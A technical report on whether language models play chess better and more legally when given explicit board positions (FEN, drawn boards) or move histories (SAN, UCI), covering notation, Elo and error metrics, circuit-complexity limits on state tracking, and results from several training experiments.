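# Board positions versus move histories as input to language models that play chess and other games

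## Positions, move lists and how play is scored

This report covers whether language models play chess and other board games better, and break the rules less often, when they receive the current board instead of only the moves that led to it. An explicit position shows where every piece stands, as a coded line of text, a board drawn in characters or an image. A move history lists the moves played so far, and the model has to work out where the pieces are. Human players call this blindfold chess, and a test that gives the model the moves but never the board is a blindfold condition.

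Both inputs describe the same game, and an ordinary chess program can convert a move list into a board position without error. A language model could do better with either one. With a board position, the model doesn't have to track the pieces. But archives store games mostly as move lists, so its training data probably contains far more of those than coded positions, and it may handle the more familiar format better.

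A language model is a neural network, today nearly always a transformer, that learns by next-token prediction. It receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in some chess models, the name of one square. A completion model continues a text, so a tester can give it an unfinished game record and read off the next move. A chat model is further trained to answer messages, and a tester asks it in words for a move. A reasoning model writes out long reasoning before it answers, so it can go through the moves and write out the board. To find out whether a model tracks the board internally, researchers use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact, such as what stands on c6, from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes the text.

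### One position in four notations

The Ruy Lopez is a common chess opening, and the position after its first five moves serves as the example from here on. Each side advances the pawn in front of its king by two squares, each side brings out a knight, and White's bishop then attacks Black's knight. Chess notation names a square by the letter of its column (file) and the number of its row (rank), from a1 in White's left-hand corner to h8 diagonally opposite. In Standard Algebraic Notation (SAN), the moves are:

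```
1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5
```

SAN gives the piece's letter and the square it moves to. N stands for the knight, and pawns have no letter. One numbered move covers a turn by White and a turn by Black. A single turn is called a ply, so this game is five plies long. The *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994) sets out the rules for SAN. Readers of the internet newsgroup rec.games.chess wrote it so that chess programs could exchange games. Portable Game Notation (PGN) records a complete game, starting with a few lines that give the event, the players and the result, followed by the moves in SAN.

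The same moves in UCI notation are:

```
e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5
```

In UCI notation, each move consists of the starting square and the ending square. The notation is named after the Universal Chess Interface, a protocol that chess engines use to communicate with other software. Meyer-Kahlen's *UCI (=universal chess interface)* gives e1g1 for White's short castling, in which the king and rook both move but only the king's squares are recorded. It gives e7e8q for a pawn that reaches the last rank and becomes a queen.

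Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN) drops the moves and describes the position they produce:

```
r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 3 3
```

David Forsyth, a Scottish newspaper journalist, devised the original shorthand in the nineteenth century, and Steven Edwards extended it for computers. A FEN line has six fields separated by spaces.

| Field | In the example | Meaning |
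|---|---|---|
| Piece placement | r1bqkbnr/…/RNBQK2R | The eight ranks from 8 down to 1, with a slash between ranks |
| Active colour | b | Black moves next |
| Castling availability | KQkq | Both sides keep the right to castle on the king's side and the queen's side |
| En passant target | - | The last move was not a two-square pawn advance |
| Halfmove clock | 3 | Three plies since the last capture or pawn move |
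| Fullmove number | 3 | The game is in its third numbered move |

In the piece placement field, capital letters are White's pieces, lowercase letters are Black's, and a digit is the number of consecutive empty squares. The part for rank 5, 1B2p3, means one empty square, a white bishop on b5, two empty squares, a black pawn on e5 and three empty squares. The castling field records the right to castle, even when castling is not currently possible. Black keeps the right to castle on the king's side here although a bishop and a knight are in the way. The en passant field is for a special capture in which a pawn takes an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares past it. After 1.e4 the field contains e3, the square the pawn skipped, even though no black pawn is near enough to capture there.

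The last form is a board drawn in characters, with White at the bottom and a dot for each empty square:

```
r . b q k b n r
p p p p . p p p
. . n . . . . .
. B . . p . . .
. . . . P . . .
. . . . . N . .
P P P P . P P P
R N B Q K . . R
```

### What each form leaves out

A drawn board leaves out the most information. The documentation of python-chess, a widely used programming library, shows such a drawing next to the FEN of the same position. The drawing contains only the 64 squares and omits the other five FEN fields. The picture above doesn't show that it is Black's turn. A model that treated it as White's turn could propose castling, which is illegal now but will be legal for White one ply later. A fair test with a drawn board or an image has to include the side to move in words, along with the castling and en passant rights where they matter.

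FEN contains everything that decides which moves are legal, but it does not record earlier positions, which matter for draws by repetition. Under *Article 9* of the rules of FIDE, the international chess federation, a player may claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, with the same player to move and the same moves available. At the fifth occurrence, the game is drawn without a claim. Suppose both sides retreat a knight from the Ruy Lopez position and bring it back, twice: 3...Nb8 4.Ng1 Nc6 5.Nf3 Nb8 6.Ng1 Nc6 7.Nf3. The position has now occurred three times and Black can claim a draw, but the FEN differs from the original only in its two counters, which have gone from 3 and 3 to 11 and 7. The game 1.e4 e5 2.Be2 Na6 3.Bd3 Nb4 4.Be2 Nc6 5.Bc4 Nf6 6.Bb5 Ng8 7.Nf3 produces exactly the same FEN without repeating any position.

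*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (Junkin and Nathanson, 2025) lists among the limitations of its FEN-trained models that they cannot avoid certain draws without some extra mechanism. FEN does not record earlier positions, so a model that sees only FEN cannot tell when a move would repeat one. This can turn a win into a draw, but it cannot raise the number of illegal moves, because repetition never makes a move illegal. The other drawing rule that depends on the past, fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, is not affected, because FEN includes the count as its halfmove clock.

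A move list records every move in a game but does not give the resulting position. In the Ruy Lopez position, 32 pieces are on the board, and the five moves involve only five of them. The list does not give the squares of the other 27, which have not moved. A reader has to know the starting position and apply each move to it, which is why a PGN record of a game that begins from another position must include a FEN line for the start. Reconstructing the board this way takes more work as the game goes on.

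The two move notations also omit different information. UCI notation never names the piece. If White's bishop takes the knight on c6 next turn, SAN records Bxc6, with an x for the capture, while UCI records b5c6, which looks like any other move. SAN omits the starting square unless two pieces of the same kind could make the move. The rec.games.chess standard gives the example of white knights on c3 and g1 that can both reach e2, where the move is written Nce2 or Nge2. But if a black bishop pins the c3 knight, so that moving it would expose the king, only the other knight can legally go there and the correct text is Ne2. A reader needs to know the board position to interpret that correctly. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, chose UCI for a related reason. A SAN record that breaks off at the letter B doesn't show which of White's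 two bishops is about to move, whereas a UCI record that breaks off at f1 identifies the bishop by its square.

The omissions are different in Othello, which is played on an eight-by-eight board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Play starts with four discs in the centre. Players take turns placing a disc so that one or more opposing discs lie in a straight line between it and another disc of the player's own colour, and then flip the discs in between. A player with no such move passes, and when neither can move, the player with more discs wins. An Othello move list gives the square played on each move but not the flips, so it shows which squares have discs on them but not their current colour.

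### Counting illegal moves

When a tester asks a model for a move, its answer is legal, illegal or unreadable. In the Ruy Lopez position, a6 is legal, Nxe4 is illegal because no black knight attacks e4, and "Develop the knight" is unreadable because it doesn't name a specific move. The illegal-move rate is the share of all answers that are illegal moves. The legal rate is the share of all answers that are legal moves, so unreadable answers lower it too.

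The two measures can point in opposite directions. Take an invented test in which a model answers the same 100 positions once with the board and once with the moves:

| Input | Legal | Readable but illegal | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Move history | 70 | 10 | 20 |

The model makes fewer illegal moves with the move history than with the board (10% against 15%), but also fewer legal ones (70% against 80%). Excluding unreadable answers does not help, because the illegal share is then 12.5% for the move history and about 16% for the board. The move history still looks better, partly because the model gave no usable answer in a fifth of the move-history cases.

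Whether notation counts as unreadable also depends on the software that reads it. The rec.games.chess standard requires the letter O in castling (O-O) and says that zeros can confuse programs. It also lets programs repair sloppy notation and warns that they differ in what they accept. A strict program and a lenient one can therefore give the same model different scores.

Junkin and Nathanson avoid the problem by reporting the stages separately. On about 12,800 positions, a Llama model from Meta that they had trained on FEN gave a readable move 99.94% of the time and a legal one 99.91% of the time, so about 0.03% of its answers, or roughly four, were readable but illegal. Their prompt also listed every legal move in the position, so the model could in principle have stayed legal by copying from the list. A score obtained with such a list is weak evidence that the model can work out the legal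 moves from the board.

Next-token prediction allows a more specific test. A model trained on UCI notation and given the text e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1 should next predict the square the bishop on f1 moves to. Five squares are legal: e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. If the model predicts g1, it may have failed to track which kind of piece is on f1, and if it predicts g2, it may have failed to account for White's own pawn there. Toshniwal and colleagues built their evaluation on prompts of this kind. Their legal-move accuracy counts any of the five squares as correct, while their exact-move accuracy counts only the square the player chose in the game.

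Even if a model rarely makes illegal moves, the chance of at least one grows over a game. If a model's answers are legal 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a one-in-three chance of making at least one illegal move in 40 turns. The outcome then depends on the tester's rules, which may end the game at the first illegal move or let the model try again. In their full games, Junkin and Nathanson counted a game as lost only after more than five illegal moves in a row.

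### Measuring playing strength

Legality is a floor, and a model can play legal moves all day and lose every game. The usual measure of strength over full games is the Elo rating, a number that predicts results between two players from the difference in their ratings. If a player has rating R and the opponent has rating R′, the expected score per game, with a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R' - R)/400}}$$

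Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 200-point lead raises it to 0.76, the example in ChessBase's *The Elo rating system*, and a 400-point lead raises it to about 0.91. After a game, the rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets the size of the step. FIDE (2023) uses a K of 40 for newcomers, 20 for most other players and 10 for those who have reached 2400. With a K of 20, a player who draws against someone rated 200 points lower loses about five points.

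An Elo rating is relative to the opponents used to calculate it. Junkin and Nathanson rated their models in games against weakened versions of the engine Stockfish, which they assigned ratings from 1320 to 2788, and they caution that the results are not directly equivalent to human ratings. Comparisons between studies that used different opponents need the same caution. Comparing board and move-list input within one study, against the same opponents, is much safer.

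A rating is also less certain when it is based on few games. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, says Elo's fundamental weakness is that it treats all ratings as equally precise. Glicko ratings, which Glickman invented in the 1990s, add a measure of uncertainty, which he calls the ratings deviation (RD) in *Glicko-Boost*. A 95% interval extends twice the RD on either side of the rating. In an example from the chess site Lichess, a player with a rating of 1850 and an RD of 50 has an interval of 1750 to 1950. Tests of language models often consist of few games, and an RD of 100 gives an interval 400 points wide, so a gap of 150 points between two input formats would be weak evidence that one is better.

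Other measures work on single positions, without a finished game. Chess engines score a position in centipawns, hundredths of the value of a pawn. The centipawn loss of a move is the difference between the engine's score after the best move it found and its score after the move played, both from the mover's side. If the best move leaves a player 30 centipawns ahead and the chosen one leaves the player 170 behind, the loss is 200. Studies usually report the average over many moves. An illegal move has no score, so a study has to assign it a penalty or leave it out. Leaving illegal moves out can make a model's average look too good if the model makes them mostly in hard positions.

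The simplest measure is the share of positions in which the model picks the engine's best move. Junkin and Nathanson's Llama model reached about 58%, on the same positions in which nearly all its moves were legal. The measure is harsh, because it counts a move almost as good as the best one the same as a blunder. It also depends on how long the engine searches. In a sample session in Meyer-Kahlen's specification, after 1.e4 e5, the engine's best move is f1b5 at one ply, f1c4 at two and three plies, and g1f3 when the user stops the search.

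## What a model must compute from moves but not from a board

A chess player who receives only the moves has to work out where the pieces stand before choosing a move. A player who receives the position can start choosing at once. Junkin and Nathanson put this in mathematical form. Let G be the function that turns a game record h into a position, and let π be a rule that picks a move in a given position. A model that reads positions has to learn π. A model that reads moves has to learn the composition of the two:

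$$\text{move} = \pi(G(h))$$

Their intuition, which they don't prove, is that the composition is harder to learn than π alone. A network doesn't have to compute G as a separate stage, and it could sometimes find a good reply by recalling how similar games continued. But the current position determines which moves are legal, so a model that never breaks the rules must somehow infer the relevant parts of that position from the moves.

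Each history leads to exactly one position, but a position can have many histories. The five moves in the Ruy Lopez example can be played in six different orders that lead to the same board. White can start with Nf3, for example, and Black can play Nc6 before e5. A model that reads moves gets six different inputs, while one that reads boards gets the same input each time, apart from FEN's halfmove clock. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) compared every point in 10,000 human games with about 10 million other games from Lichess. The exact sequence of moves up to that point had occurred before in 17% of cases, and the position had occurred before in 23%. Reading positions therefore lets a model reuse what it has learned somewhat more often, but most positions are still new.

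An ideal player would never play worse from the move history than from the board, because it could compute the position and ignore everything else. If a model plays worse from moves, the cause must be the difficulty of computing G or the way the model uses the extra information.

### Rebuilding the board

In UCI notation, a short procedure finds what stands on a given square. It searches back through the record for the last move that names the square. If no move names it, the square is as it was at the start of the game. If the last such move starts there, the square is empty. If the move ends there, the piece is whatever stood on the move's starting square just before, so the procedure repeats the search for that square from that earlier point.

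In e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5, the last move involving c6 is b8c6. No earlier move involves b8, where Black starts with a knight, so c6 has a black knight. Tracing a piece that has moved six times takes six such look-ups, each depending on the one before. Ordinary captures need no special treatment. If White continues with b5c6, the search from c6 leads to the bishop instead of the knight.

Castling needs special treatment because the text e1g1 omits the rook's move from h1 to f1. Moving only the piece on e1 would leave the rook on h1. To move the rook too, the model has to identify the piece on e1 as a king, because a rook or queen can also move from e1 to g1.

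En passant removes a pawn from a square that doesn't appear in the notation for the capture. FIDE's *Appendix C. Algebraic Notation* includes a sample game in which White has a pawn on e5, Black advances a pawn from d7 to d5, and White replies exd6. White's pawn moves from e5 to d6 and removes the black pawn on d5. In UCI this is e5d6. The last move containing d5 is d7d5, so a procedure that fills each square from the last move containing it would leave the captured pawn on the board. A white queen's move from e5 to d6 would also be written e5d6, but the pawn would stay on d5. FIDE lets players add "e.p." to an en passant capture but doesn't require it.

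Promotion changes a piece's type. After e7e8q, a search back through the moves to identify the piece on e8 must stop at the letter q, or it will wrongly identify the piece as a pawn. The player can choose a queen, rook, bishop or knight, and under FIDE's *Laws of Chess* (2026) the choice doesn't depend on which pieces have been captured.

A model must search the move history differently to find the remaining parts of the position. Castling rights depend on whether the king or the rook has moved earlier in the game. The right to capture en passant depends only on the last ply. Walker and Lyons divide a complete position into 75 labels, one for each square and 11 for the side to move, the special rights and the move counters. A model doesn't need all 75 to play a legal move. To move a knight, for example, it needs the knight's square, its destination and enough of the area around its own king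 to rule out a check. A model that has part of the board wrong can therefore still play many legal moves.

### When the record omits the starting square

SAN makes one part of this easier and another part harder. The text Nc6 names the piece, so a single look-up shows that a knight arrived on c6. But the reader has to work out which knight moved. Usually only one could have. In the following game, the answer depends on pieces that take no part in the move:

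```
1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 d6 4. d3 Ne7
```

Black has knights on c6 and g8, both one jump away from e7. Black's third move, d6, opened the diagonal between White's bishop on b5 and the black king on e8. The bishop now pins the knight on c6, so "Ne7" must refer to the knight on g8. To work this out, a model has to know that the bishop is on b5, that d7 is empty and that the king is on e8. It doesn't need to do this with UCI, which writes the move as g8e7 and so includes the starting square. If Black had played 3...a6 instead, the pawn on d7 would shield the king, both knights could legally go to e7, and the move would have to be written as Nge7 or Nce7.

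A model that picks the wrong knight gets two squares wrong, because it represents c6 as empty and g8 as still holding a knight. If White then plays Bxc6+, the record shows a capture on a square that the model represents as empty. A model could in principle use that contradiction to correct itself.

People sometimes include the extra letter in this case, though computer-generated records leave it out. *Parsing PGN files*, a post on chess.com, says its writer would probably include it when writing a game down by hand. If a model is trained on both kinds of record, its data may contain both Ne7 and Nge7 for the same move. FIDE also accepts a longer form, such as Ng1f3, that gives the piece and both squares.

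*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related difficulty in computer code, where a reader can't always see every action that changes a variable. The paper models this as a probabilistic process in which occasional lines reveal the current state. SAN is a milder case, because a reader with the correct board can always work out the starting square that the notation omits.

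### How small errors add up

Suppose a model updates its board after every ply, gets each update right with probability 1 − e, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake. After n plies, its board is correct with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

After 80 plies, or 40 moves by each side, the chance that the model's board is still correct is 92% if its error rate per ply is 0.1%, and 45% if the rate is 1%. To have a correct board 99% of the time at that point, the model could make only about one error in 8,000 plies. A model that receives the position does not accumulate errors in this way, because it reads the board afresh each time.

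Real models don't fit these assumptions well. A transformer can go back to the whole move record at each ply instead of carrying a board forward from the last one, so a mistake at ply 30 need not persist at ply 31. Walker and Lyons trained small networks to output the full position after every ply. On new human games, a four-layer transformer got 99.86% of positions exactly right and 97.35% of games right from beginning to end. The games average 69 plies, so if the errors were scattered at random, only about 91% of games would be free of them, which shows that the errors cluster in a few games.

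The errors also tend to be brief, averaging only three or four wrong positions per game that has any. If each first error came at a random point and lasted until the end of the game, more than 1% of all positions would be wrong, but only 0.14% are. This suggests that the model recovers, although errors that begin near the end of a game would also look brief.

The error rate also depends on the kind of game. Walker and Lyons tested games of random legal moves, cut to the same lengths as the human games. A six-layer transformer got 99.96% of positions right in human games and 97.38% in random ones, an error rate roughly 65 times as high. A low error rate in ordinary games is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low in unusual ones.

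In full-length random games, the same transformer was right about 90% of the time between plies 80 and 100, and 73% of the time between plies 240 and 260. A constant error rate would predict about 74% for the later range, so the formula fits well up to that point. Between plies 400 and 420, the formula predicts about 61%, but the model got 0.04%. Human games rarely last that long, so the model had little training at such lengths. The score also overstates the errors, because it counts a position as wrong if even a move counter is wrong. About 96% of the individual labels were still correct.

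### What a fixed number of layers can track

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. This seems poorly suited to a long chain of updates in which each depends on the last. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) makes this precise by proving a result about chess.

The proof uses circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows. NC¹ is the class that can be solved by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. In both classes, the number of gates may grow only polynomially, and TC⁰ circuits may also use gates that check whether at least k of their inputs are 1. A problem is NC¹-hard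 if every problem in NC¹ can be turned into a case of it by a very simple translation. A constant-depth solution to one NC¹-hard problem would therefore give a constant-depth solution to every problem in NC¹.

Earlier work had shown that transformers answering immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. Researchers widely believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve an NC¹-hard problem for inputs of every length.

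One such problem is to follow five objects through a long series of swaps. Merrill and colleagues show how to build the swaps from chess moves. They start from a position with a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. These twelve plies exchange the pieces on a8 and c8, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1:

```
a8a7 a1b1 c8c6 b1a1 a7c7 a1b1 c6a6 b1a1 c7c8 a1b1 a6a8 b1a1
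```

Similar move sequences swap the other pairs. A method that could always tell whether the rook is back on a8 would solve the five-object problem, so tracking a chess board from moves in this notation is NC¹-hard.

The proof covers UCI notation, which writes a8a7 whether a rook or a queen makes the move. In SAN the move would be Ra7 or Qa7, and a reader could find the rook by looking up Black's last rook move. Merrill and colleagues note that standard notation may make tracking easier. *M²RNN* (2026), which proposes a new kind of recurrent network, lists chess among the tasks at least as hard as the five-object problem, but this proof supports that only for notation like UCI. The proof also ignores draws. Its games keep repeating positions, and FIDE's rules would end them the fifth time a position occurred.

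The theorem concerns records of unlimited length, but real games are short. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) study systems with a fixed, finite set of states, where each input symbol moves the system to its next state. They show that the depth a network needs to track such a system grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. By their calculation, 32 layers are enough for inputs of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers for up to 440,000. An 80-ply game is within the smaller limit at one token per ply but not at two. These figures are only a rough guide for chess, because the result assumes a fixed number of states and doesn't show how wide a network would have to be to handle the enormous number of chess positions.

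Training may also fail to find a solution that exists. When Merrill and colleagues trained transformers on a close relative of the five-object problem, longer sequences required more layers, while a one-layer recurrent network handled every length. The transformers also needed more layers for longer sequences on an easier task, even though constant-depth circuits can solve it. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) describes two tracking tasks with almost the same structure, but transformers generalize to longer inputs much better on one than on the other. Earlier theory doesn't explain the difference.

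*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tracking tasks into four levels, according to how a variable changes:

| Level | Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set once and never changed | x = 4 |
| 2 | Overwritten with a stated value | x = 4, later x = 2 |
| 3 | Changed using its own value | x = x + 5 |
| 4 | Copied from or swapped with another variable | x = y |

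If the same conjecture holds, one idealised type of transformer can solve everything up to level 3 and nothing beyond it. Nc6 in SAN resembles level 2 because it gives the new contents of c6, whereas the UCI move b8c6 resembles level 4 because it copies the contents of b8 to c6. The comparison is loose, since SAN doesn't show which square has become empty, but it helps explain why SAN might be easier to track.

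The same work tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All did well on levels 1 and 2 but fell to chance on levels 3 and 4 once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. An 80-ply game in UCI has fewer than 400 characters, so these failures don't imply that the models would lose track of an ordinary game.

According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), some recurrent networks can do the hard kind of tracking that transformers cannot, but they are worse at recalling details from earlier in a text. In Walker and Lyons's tests on human games, a recurrent network with about 8 million parameters got 99% of positions right, while a transformer of similar size got 74%. With 35 to 37 million parameters, both got 99.96%.

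In theory, a transformer can compute more when it writes out its reasoning, because it can use its own text as memory. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, finds that essentially all known results for transformers without written reasoning stay inside TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that a transformer can simulate any finite-state system if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input length. The gain is slight if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

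A chess model could write out all 64 squares after every ply, which takes about 5,000 symbols for an 80-ply game, and then choose its move from an explicit position. The error formula fits this procedure better than it fits a transformer that answers immediately, because each written board builds on the previous one. The model keeps copying a misplaced bishop until another piece captures it or the model rechecks the moves.

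### What a board leaves undone and what a history adds

A model that receives a board still has to read it and apply the rules. This is the FEN for the pinned-knight game just before Black's fourth move:

```
r1bqkbnr/ppp2ppp/2np4/1B2p3/4P3/3P1N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 0 4
```

The pin makes the natural-looking move Nd4 illegal here. To find the pin, a model has to locate b5, c6, d7 and e8 in four different rows, and add up letters and digits in each row to find the right column. Standard tokenizers, which split text into tokens, make this harder. Junkin and Nathanson found that these tokenizers merged neighbouring pieces such as "pk" into one token. Neither of the two pretrained language models they tried learned successfully until the researchers split the text into single characters and replaced each digit with separate empty squares.

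The errors that Toshniwal and colleagues found in models trained on UCI moves show which problems a board might solve. They gave each model 1,000 game records, each followed by the starting square of the next move, and sorted the illegal answers by cause:

| Cause of the illegal move | Trained on 15,000 games | Trained on 200,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong movement for the piece on that square | 168 | 1 |
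| Another piece blocks the path | 48 | 10 |
| The player's own king ends up in check | 40 | 12 |

With more training, the models almost stopped mistaking one type of piece for another. Errors involving blocked paths and checks, which depend on several pieces at once, remained more common. A model may make such an error because it lost track of a piece or because it failed to apply the rule. Giving it the board would fix only the first problem.

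A move history also contains information that a board lacks. It shows whether a position has occurred before, which matters for draws by repetition. It also shows how the opening developed, and in a familiar opening a model can continue from memory without tracking the board. Complete game records may name the opening, since *PGN-Standard* defines optional fields for its name and its code in the *Encyclopedia of Chess Openings*.

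The history also gives clues to the players' strength. PGN files can include Elo ratings and titles, and the moves themselves show how well each side has played. Walker and Lyons cite work by Karvonen (2024) on whether models trained on game records represent player skill internally. Information about skill can make a model play worse, because a model trained to predict human moves learns to imitate the players in its data, and after a series of blunders, another weak move may be the most likely continuation. A FEN of the same position gives much less evidence of how badly the players played.

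## Models trained on moves compared with models trained on positions

A direct way to measure the effect of the input is to train two identical models on the same games, one on the moves and one on the positions, and compare how they play. The closest experiments to this each change something else too, so the effect of the input has to be separated from the effects of those other changes.

### Adding piece names to a move list

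The first controlled experiment measured how much a small amount of board information adds to a move list. In *Learning Chess Blindfolded* (also titled *Chess as a Testbed*), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a network from scratch on chess alone. It had the design of the smallest GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 12 layers and about 85 million parameters. The training sets contained 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 games in UCI notation, with one token per square, so a normal ply takes two tokens.

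UCI notation never names the piece, so the researchers added tokens that do. In one version, a token for the type of piece appears before a random share of the moves during training. The record e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 might then look like this, with P for pawn:

```
e2 e4 P e7 e5 g1 f3
```

Piece-type tokens appear with 25% of moves in the two smaller training sets and 15% in the largest, the shares that worked best in validation. The test games contain no piece-type tokens, so the model receives the same plain moves as a model trained without them. In another version, the piece type precedes every move in both training and testing.

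These tokens give much less information than a full board position. An N before g1f3 identifies the piece on g1 but not what is on the other 63 squares, which is roughly as much as SAN provides. The experiment therefore compares a bare move list with a slightly richer one, and doesn't include a model that takes complete positions as input.

Toshniwal and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 game records, each 51 to 100 plies long, that were not in the training data. In the starting-square task, the record ends with a piece type, and the model has to name the square of a piece of that type that can legally move. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 N, the correct answers are f3 and b1, the squares of White's knights. This mostly tests whether the model can locate the pieces. The model trained with random piece tokens gave a correct square 91.3% of the time after 15,000 games and 100% after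 200,000. A model trained without the tokens can't be tested this way, because N never appeared in its training data.

The ending-square task, in which the record ends with the starting square of the next move and the model has to give a legal destination, works for every version. The models gave legal answers at these rates:

| Training games | Moves only | Piece names on some training moves | Piece names on every move, also in the test |
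|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 88.4% | 87.0% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.7% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 97.0% | 98.2% |

With 15,000 training games, adding the random piece names removed more than half of the illegal answers. With 200,000 games, the model trained on plain moves learned what the piece names had taught without needing them. It did slightly better than the model trained with piece names, by seven answers in 1,000, but that difference could easily be chance.

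The piece names also greatly reduced only one kind of error. With 15,000 games, they cut the number of answers that used the wrong movement for the piece from 168 to 20. Answers that ran through another piece rose from 48 to 58, and answers that left the king in check barely changed, from 40 to 38. When every move came with a piece name, wrong movements fell to one but blocked paths rose to 99. Some of that rise probably comes from how the errors are sorted. A model that mistakes a rook for a bishop makes a movement error, but once it identifies the rook correctly, it can still run the rook into a pawn. Even so, naming the moved piece did little to help the model account for the others. A full position might help more because it includes all the pieces.

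The legal rates in the table are for the piece the player actually moved. The researchers also gave the models the square of a different piece, chosen at random from those with a legal move. After 200,000 games, the model trained on plain moves chose a legal destination 91.9% of the time, and the one that always had piece names did so 95.2% of the time, so the piece names still helped in this test. The model trained on plain moves did worst when the king was in check and another piece had to deal with it, getting 16 of 33 such cases wrong. In one of them, the black queen on c8 had a single legal move, to c7, and the model chose c6.

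The models also matched the human player's actual destination square more often. After training on 200,000 games, they did so 52.0% of the time with plain moves, 54.7% with random piece names in training and 56.7% with piece names throughout. These gaps are small for a test of 1,000 positions, but they are in the same direction for all three training sets. They remained at 200,000 games even though legal rates for the players' own moves had nearly converged.

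### Cutting off the early moves

If a model has to infer the board from the moves, it should do worse when it can't look back at the whole game. Toshniwal and colleagues tested this by letting each token attend only to the 50 most recent tokens, or about 25 plies. At least half of every test record lies outside that window. Information from earlier moves can still reach a token through successive layers, but it is harder to use. The share of legal predictions on the ending-square task fell from 74.0% to 69.5% with 15,000 training games and from 92.9% to 86.0% with 50,000.

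With 200,000 games, the published figure falls from 97.7% to 95.8%, but the lower number may be a mistake. All five numbers in its row, for the 50-token window, are identical to those for the Performer, a transformer variant that approximates attention to the full record. Toshniwal's doctoral thesis, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), repeats both rows. The Performer's row is probably the correct one, because a separate count of errors lists 42 illegal answers in 1,000 for the Performer, which matches 95.8%. The losses with the smaller training sets don't depend on the doubtful row.

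The input to a model trained on moves gets longer with each move, whereas a position takes up about as much text at ply 100 as at ply 5.

Toshniwal and colleagues also trained an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network that carries a fixed-size summary from token to token and can't look back at earlier tokens. Its answers were legal 60.2%, 73.8% and 93.4% of the time with the three training sets, well below the transformer each time. The LSTM had only 24 to 32 million parameters, against the transformer's 85 million. Small recurrent networks did well in Walker and Lyons's tests, possibly because they trained on far more games and learned to output the board, whereas the LSTM was trained only to predict moves.

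### Training on full positions

Junkin and Nathanson went further in October 2025 and trained models on complete positions as well as on moves. Their positions came from ChessBench, a dataset that Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built from 10 million human games on Lichess by having Stockfish evaluate the moves in every position. The three models differed in several ways:

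| | Move model | Llama | Bidirectional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | PGN | FEN and a legal-move list | FEN |
| Attention | Causal | Causal | Bidirectional |
| Before chess training | Untrained | Pretrained on text by Meta | Untrained |
| Chess data | Games of Stockfish against weaker engines | ChessBench | ChessBench |
| Chose the engine's best move | About 40% | About 58% | Over 60% |
| Estimated Elo | 2000, as White only | 2630 | About 2680 |

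With causal attention, each token can use only the tokens before it, as in an ordinary language model. In the FEN of the Ruy Lopez position, the black knight on c6 comes before the white bishop on b5 that attacks it, so a causal model processes the knight without access to the bishop and can combine the two only at a later token. Bidirectional attention lets every token use every other. Junkin and Nathanson mainly wanted to know whether causal attention makes a model much worse at reading a board, and the small gap between the two position models suggests that it doesn't.

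Both position models played much better than the move model. Junkin and Nathanson report that Llama led by about 500 Elo points, although the ratings in their appendix give a lead of 630. A 500-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 0.95 per game and a 630-point lead to about 0.97. The move model's rating also depends on which colour it played. Junkin and Nathanson write in one place that it played only as White, but in another that it lost every game as Black, which lowers its overall rating to 1301.

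Llama's advantage appeared only after the FEN was split into single characters. With the standard tokenizers, neither Llama nor Pythia, a smaller pretrained model, converged in training. If the experiment had used only those tokenizers, the move model would have beaten both, and move lists would have seemed the better input.

*Chessformer* (2026) raises a related problem with transformers that treat the 64 squares as a single line, which puts e4 and e5 eight places apart although they are adjacent on the board. An explicit position contains the whole board, but this ordering can make it hard for a model to use. The paper's own models give each square a token and avoid the one-dimensional ordering.

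### Legal moves from either input

All three of Junkin and Nathanson's models made legal moves nearly 100% of the time. This is weak evidence that Llama knew the rules, because its prompt listed the legal moves. Junkin and Nathanson also describe their FEN training as classification over legal moves, so it is unclear whether the bidirectional model could have chosen an illegal one. The result is more informative for the model trained on moves, because PGN does not list the legal moves.

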